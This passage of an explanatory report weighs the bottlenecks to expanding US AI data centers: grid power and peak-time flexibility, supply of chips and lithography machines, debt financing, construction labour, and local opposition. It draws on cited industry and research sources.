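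Some of the largest off-grid plans remain uncertain. One would use gas to power up to 4.4 GW of AI computing at a former coal plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, but The Information described it as still prospective. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, lost a third of its market value in one day after a possible tenant ended a $150 million funding deal, according to Latitude Media.

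### Using less power at peak times

A data center that cut its power use during the few hours of peak demand could use the grid's spare capacity for the rest of the year, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional explains.

A 2025 Duke University study estimated that existing US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand, about a tenth of national peak demand, if large new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use at the right times. A site that otherwise runs constantly could do this by shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, running at half power for 44 hours, or running at three-quarters power for 88 hours.

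In principle, 76 GW would more than cover the roughly 58 GW that data centers add to peak demand between 2025 and 2030 in Berkeley Lab's reference case. But SemiAnalysis forecasts that companies will add about 93 GW from 2026 through 2028, which would exceed 76 GW within three years. Dwarkesh Podcast concludes that 76 GW would cover only the growth from 2026 to 2028 in the more bullish AI scenarios.

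The spare capacity is also spread across the country. Dwarkesh Podcast points out that no local grid has 1 GW or 10 GW to spare, and suggests that companies could use the spare capacity by building many data centers of about 100 MW. That would suit a company serving users in many places. A company that wanted 4 GW for training would still need new power plants and transmission lines, unless it split the training run among dozens of sites.

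Power cuts this short would cost little, although a common objection is that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. A gigawatt of AI data centers earning $10–12 billion a year would lose about $25–30 million by giving up 0.25% of its computing, but the full $10–12 billion by waiting an extra year for a grid connection. Data centers designed for 99% availability can already be down for up to 88 hours a year, four times the 22 hours in the Duke estimate.

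The data center might be able to avoid idling any chips by postponing less urgent work, drawing on batteries or running backup generators. Meta saves money by leaving backup generators out of some sites, but those sites would have one fewer option, which could make it harder for them to get a flexible connection.

Still, few data centers have agreed to such cuts. Ostrovsky says that if flexibility were easy, they would already be using it, and calls the technical solutions early proposals. Operators may have promised their own customers uninterrupted service, and demand for AI could be high on the same hot afternoons when the grid is short of power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could unlock tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. New rules for flexible connections remove one of these obstacles in Texas. Elsewhere,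 a company that offers to cut its power use may still have to wait in the same queue as one that does not.

### Chips

Power matters less if companies cannot get enough chips to use it. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Sam Altman said in February 2026 that chips were the main constraint but that energy would probably become the main constraint by 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that demand for chips still exceeded supply that November, even though the computing capacity of Google's AI chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom had doubled in one quarter.

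Dylan Patel expects US power supply to grow without much trouble and the production of processors and memory to be the main limits by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his interview. This is consistent with his firm's warnings about the grid because he expects much of the new power to come from on-site plants. Epoch AI similarly expected chips to be a tighter limit than power for some time in a hypothetical national AI project.

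Patel's argument about processors rests on the supply of machines that print the smallest circuits onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The investor site Longport reports his estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity requires about 3.5 machines, and that ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. If 3.5 machines can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, the new machines would raise annual output by at most 20 GW in 2026 and 29 GW in 2030. Reaching those figures would require using every new machine for AI, but phones and other computers need advanced chips too. Each machine works for many years, so total output could still become very large, but chipmakers could not suddenly double it if more power became available.

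### Money and workers

By mid-2026, lenders were willing to lend very large sums for AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's projects, most of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion will pay for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing.

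Much of that debt relied on support from larger companies. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it did not back, although the unbacked part would also be repaid later in a default. Google offered similar support for the data centers. If a slump hit the whole industry, Anthropic and its guarantors could run into trouble at the same time.

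Epoch AI found in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter (*AI data centers*). The Information's report on a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies describes capital as the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that puts the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

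At $38–50 billion per gigawatt, the 20 GW or so that Dylan Patel expects US companies to add in 2026 would cost about $0.8–1 trillion. Building 84 GW in 2030 would cost $3.2–4.2 trillion at the same prices, or somewhat less if the 84 GW includes cooling. Epoch AI reports that worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies have been able to fund the current pace of construction, but a shortage of money could easily prevent the much faster growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of the decade.

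Companies also need people to build the sites. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that the 1.2 GW Abilene project employed more than 5,000 workers and calculates that 100 GW would need about 417,000 at the same rate. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Higher pay could attract people from other projects, but training new electricians takes years.

### Local opposition

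Neighbors can stop a project even when its owner has the chips, money and power source. Some places have imposed temporary bans on new data centers. By August 2026, opponents had challenged these bans in court as unconstitutional, according to a headline from the news site Heatmap listed in the newsletter Faster, Please!. A ban in one county may only move a project to another, as xAI's move to Mississippi suggests, but bans across many states would be harder to avoid.

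Axios' *Future of Energy* describes objections to data centers over land, electricity prices and grid reliability, and reports that the civil rights group NAACP organized an event called "Stop Dirty Data". The effect on household bills is less clear than the debate suggests. Ostrovsky cites Berkeley Lab research showing that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower average retail prices. From 2020 to 2025, prices in states with many data centers, such as Virginia and Iowa, often rose less than the national average. More recent increases in wholesale prices may change this pattern.

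On-site plants can keep some of the cost of new power off other customers' bills, but they expose people nearby to more pollution. Fuel cells could reduce that pollution. With as much spare capacity as the Shackelford County project has, they would cost about $2–3 billion more than engines per gigawatt of IT power, or 6% to 9% of the cost of the data center. Supply would be a bigger problem than price, because Bloom's planned output of 2 GW a year would be enough for only about 1.2 GW of IT power.
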